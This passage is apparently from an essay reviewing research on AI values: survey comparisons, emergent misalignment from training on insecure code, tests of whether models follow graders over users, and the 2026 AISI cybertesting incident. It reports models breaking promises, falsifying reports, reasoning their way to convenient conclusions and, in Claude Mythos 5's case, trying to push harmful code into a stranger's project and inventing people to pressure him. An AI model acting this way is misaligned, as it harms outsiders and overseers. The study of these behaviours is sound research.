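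Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 immediately and a different sum after a delay of up to five years. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, in which value falls quickly over short delays and more slowly over long ones. A constant discount rate fit the answers badly. Larger models followed the hyperbolic curve more closely than smaller ones. People also tend to discount hyperbolically, which can make them change their minds for no good reason as a date approaches, so it isn't something one would design into a good planner. The result supports the view that models inherit values from human text, but only modestly, because the models had no use for the money and may have been repeating what people say about it.

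Comparing a model with people in general hides large differences among people. Mazeika and colleagues compared models' opinions on 150 American policies with those of more than 30 politicians and party averages, and found that the models clustered together on the left. Another language model simulated the politicians' answers, so the result depends partly on how accurately it represented their views.

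In *Which Humans?* (2023), Mohammad Atari and colleagues put questions from the World Values Survey to OpenAI's GPT and compared its answers with those that people in 65 countries had given. GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and similar countries. The further a country's culture was from that of the United States, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's, with a correlation of −0.70 (zero would mean no linear relationship).

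That is stronger evidence that training data shapes a model's answers, because the pattern matches who writes most of the English-language internet. It also undermines the idea that a model either has human values or lacks them. An American might find the model's views on divorce ordinary, while a villager in Pakistan might find them as foreign as a Californian's. Someone who thinks AI will be more alien than aliens could reply that both are judging only the model's answers to a questionnaire, which it could give without holding the values they express.

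### Bad code and bad characters

The questionnaire results come from finished models. Researchers can also study a model's values by changing its training slightly and seeing what else changes.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with a security flaw and didn't tell the user. The examples contained nothing about politics or philosophy. Yet when the researchers later asked the model about such things, it sometimes answered that AIs should enslave humans, and it sometimes gave dangerous advice to people who only said they were bored. On eight questions the researchers had selected, it gave answers of this sort about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

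The researchers repeated the training, except that the user now asked for flawed code for a class on computer security. The model saw the same kind of code but hardly misbehaved afterwards, so the bad code alone didn't cause the misbehavior. In the original training, the model seems to have learned what sort of assistant would secretly give people bad code, and then to have behaved like that sort of assistant elsewhere.

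Researchers at OpenAI later found a pattern of internal activity that supports this reading and was strongest when a model processed the words of morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made a well-behaved model misbehave, and a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to correct a corrupted model. Learning to cheat can have the same effect as training on bad code. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite several experiments in which models that learned to cheat on graded tasks also behaved worse on unrelated ones.

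These results are the best support so far for the idea that training selects among human-like characters that the model learned from text. If the model had some strange goal of its own, such as making paperclips, it is hard to see why training on a few thousand lines of bad code would turn it into a recognisable villain who admires dictators. However, most answers were normal even on the selected questions, villainous answers were less common on a wider set of questions, and many other models showed less of the effect.

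Yudkowsky and Soares could draw the gloomier lesson that a model's good character can't have gone very deep if so little training can replace it. A human programmer who spent a month writing shoddy code for an unpleasant client wouldn't usually come to support slavery. Their conclusion seems right, though the same shallowness let the OpenAI researchers repair the model easily.

### Whom the model is trying to please

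Developers give a model much of its skill through reinforcement learning, in which a program called a grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. As with the AI that painted a barn red, we can't tell from a model's good behaviour in training whether it values doing what users ask or only values high scores.

Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research, separated the two motives by changing what a model believed about its grader. They generated thousands of false documents, including memos, style guides and news articles. In one set, the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and users preferred double ones, while in the other set these preferences were reversed. They trained one copy of a model on each set, then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks. If each copy used the style it believed the grader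 liked, the model was following the grader rather than the users. The documents described what people and graders preferred but not how any AI behaved, so the model couldn't be imitating an AI in the documents.

They checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. In most cases it correctly identified whom the model had been trained to please, although the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests.

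They then applied it to four snapshots of o3, an OpenAI model, from one long run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. On average over 14 kinds of coding task, later snapshots sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an imaginary European law. When those three conflicted with one another, the model's choices stayed much the same throughout the run, so it hadn't just become more obedient to everybody. The shift toward the grader was clear on some tasks and doubtful on others.

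In the most striking test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then found it couldn't finish its task without that tool. This time, the documents were about whether the grader cared more about honesty or about finishing the task.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
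|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The late snapshot looks very honest in the right-hand column, and anyone who saw only that column would think training had made the model more honest. A second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports, had a similar result.

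This result supports the view that training decides what an AI values, but it is evidence against the more optimistic version of that view. Both snapshots had learned from the same human writing, and the model moved away from the people it was supposed to serve as the amount of reinforcement learning changed. The result is also consistent with the argument that good behaviour in training reveals little about the goal behind it.

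Marks and colleagues, who think that training refines a human-like character, can fairly answer that this run left out the safety training meant to do much of the refining. They can also say that a pupil who cares only about what will be in the exam is a thoroughly human character. But pupils usually have friends, hobbies and a life after school that limit how far they will go for grades, and it isn't clear what would limit the model in the same way.

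The effect may not be general. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) ran the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Højmark and colleagues found large differences between models when they compared two open models with versions that other researchers had trained to cheat. They measured how far each model's style followed the grader. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, this rose from 33 percentage points in the original to 86 in the version trained to cheat. For the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. So reinforcement learning can produce a model that works for its grader, but how often it does depends on details that nobody has fully identified.

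### Why varied training might favour the grader

What an AI system comes to value may depend on how varied its training is. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apollo Research and three other organisations, tries to replace verbal arguments about such questions with measurements. It presents a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that if the total amount of training stays the same, more varied tasks will favour strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward.

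Suppose a model can succeed at a task either through a habit useful only for that kind of task or by working out what the grader will reward. At first the habit is 100 times stronger. Each strategy doubles in strength with every 100 rounds of successful practice. After 1,000 rounds on one kind of task, both have doubled ten times, so the habit is still 100 times stronger.

If the 1,000 rounds are divided equally among ten kinds of task, each habit gets only 100 rounds of practice and doubles in strength once. Working out what the grader wants is useful in all ten, so it still doubles ten times, to 1,024 times its original strength. It ends up about five times as strong as any of the habits.

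*Physics of RL*, an essay with a toy model of the same process, finds that enough variety will let reward-seeking win in the model, however rare it is to begin with. Roughly, each tenfold reduction in its starting frequency requires multiplying the variety by the same factor.

Developers vary the training tasks because variety makes models more capable, so if the prediction holds for real training, models will become more dangerous as they become more useful. The prediction resembles the claim that agents face common pressures whatever their origin. Models need high scores in many training tasks, much as evolved animals need energy in many habitats.

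But the same arithmetic applies to any strategy that succeeds everywhere, including doing what the user actually wants. That strategy may also have a head start, because a model has read about many more helpful people than people who study automatic graders. Satisfying the grader gains its advantage from cases where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants. Careful developers can make such cases rarer once they have found them.

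Good traits sometimes seem to spread in this way. OpenAI researchers reported in 2026 that rewarding a model for traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations improved its behaviour on many other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the main result on the small open model GPT-OSS-20B with only 100 steps of training. The model improved in areas that the training hadn't covered, and it held up better when prompted to play a harmful character. Samyani and Jozdien got much weaker results on other models, perhaps because their training examples weren't good enough for those models or because the newer models had less room to improve.

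This is the reverse of the experiment with bad code. Both suggest that a model learns its character from examples that cover only a small part of what it does, which the coin-chasing AI in the video game could not do. Neither shows whether that character would survive a long run of reinforcement learning that rewarded a different one.

### Knowing that an act is harmful and doing it anyway

Berg and Kaiser found that a model could represent the difference between pleasant and unpleasant states long before that difference had much effect on its choices. A model's moral knowledge may similarly have little effect on its conduct, and this happened outside the laboratory in July 2026.

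The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well AI systems, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, could solve cybersecurity puzzles. The test allowed internet access, and the testers had switched off the safeguards that Anthropic adds to models for general release. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project and invented people to pressure that stranger. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

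While it did this, the model described its target as a made-up character in the test. If it sincerely believed that, the incident was a mistake about facts rather than values. To find out whether it did, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the notes the model had written to itself just before the attack, added evidence that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue in a safe simulation. In separate runs, they also asked it directly whether an attack would be permitted and whether it would hurt anyone.

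After the researchers added about four pieces of evidence to its notes, the model answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was against the rules. But it didn't attack any less often, and with sixteen pieces of evidence it still attacked in every run. It usually stopped only when the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, and even then it attacked in three of 25 runs.

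An order not to attack had a large effect on Mythos 5, but information that somebody would get hurt had no effect the researchers could detect. A person who cared about strangers would react to both. Mythos 5 reacted more like someone who cared mainly about finishing the job within the rules.

This is awkward for the view that reason leads capable minds to good values, because Mythos 5 could recognise the harm when asked and still wasn't moved to avoid it. Of the seven models in this part of the study, all but Claude Opus 5.5 often attacked in circumstances where they called the attack harmful when asked. This gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

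A defender of that view could point out that the model answered the question in one run and attacked in another, and that a model can answer correctly when asked about something without considering it when it acts. The attacking models explicitly considered harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of their attacks, depending on the model. Perhaps they would have stopped if they had thought about that harm properly.

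But when Mythos 5 did think about it, it tended to reason towards the convenient answer. For example, it inferred that the project's owner must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers have such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly bad argument that the models gave, all favouring the conclusion that the target was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more than the other models did, including less capable Claude models, so a lack of intelligence doesn't explain it. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and suspect that the motive was to complete the task.

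That makes Mythos 5 seem more like a builder who is behind schedule and persuades himself that a wall isn't load-bearing than like a calculating alien. Such a builder has ordinary human values and would answer correctly in a safety exam. The incident is therefore compatible with models inheriting human character, including self-deception. It is equally compatible with reinforcement learning having made the model care about finishing tasks and left it only able to talk about ethics. The orthogonality thesis is consistent with both explanations, and the incident gives it a little direct support, because a very capable system pursued a trivial goal at a stranger's expense.

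The replay was a simulation, as some models suspected, which complicates the results. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it suspected this too often. They also relied on the models' written reasoning, which may not accurately reflect why the models acted as they did.

To see how widespread the behaviour was, the researchers built 100 other simulated puzzles in which a model could be tempted to attack an outsider. The table shows the share of runs in which each model went as far as trying to deliver harmful code.

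| Model | Runs with an attempted attack |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Models with low scores held back for different reasons. Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 mostly reasoned that it would be too difficult, which suggests they might attack more often if they were better at it.

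The fall from 60% in Mythos 5 to almost nothing in the Claude models that followed it may be partly due to the newer models recognizing the test. They suspected much more often that someone was testing their ethics, whereas Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the fall comes from models caring more about the people they might harm and how much from models getting better at noticing tests. If the improvement is real, it is an encouraging sign of what training can do, because developers changed how a model treats strangers within months, while natural selection and culture took many thousands of years to do as much for us.
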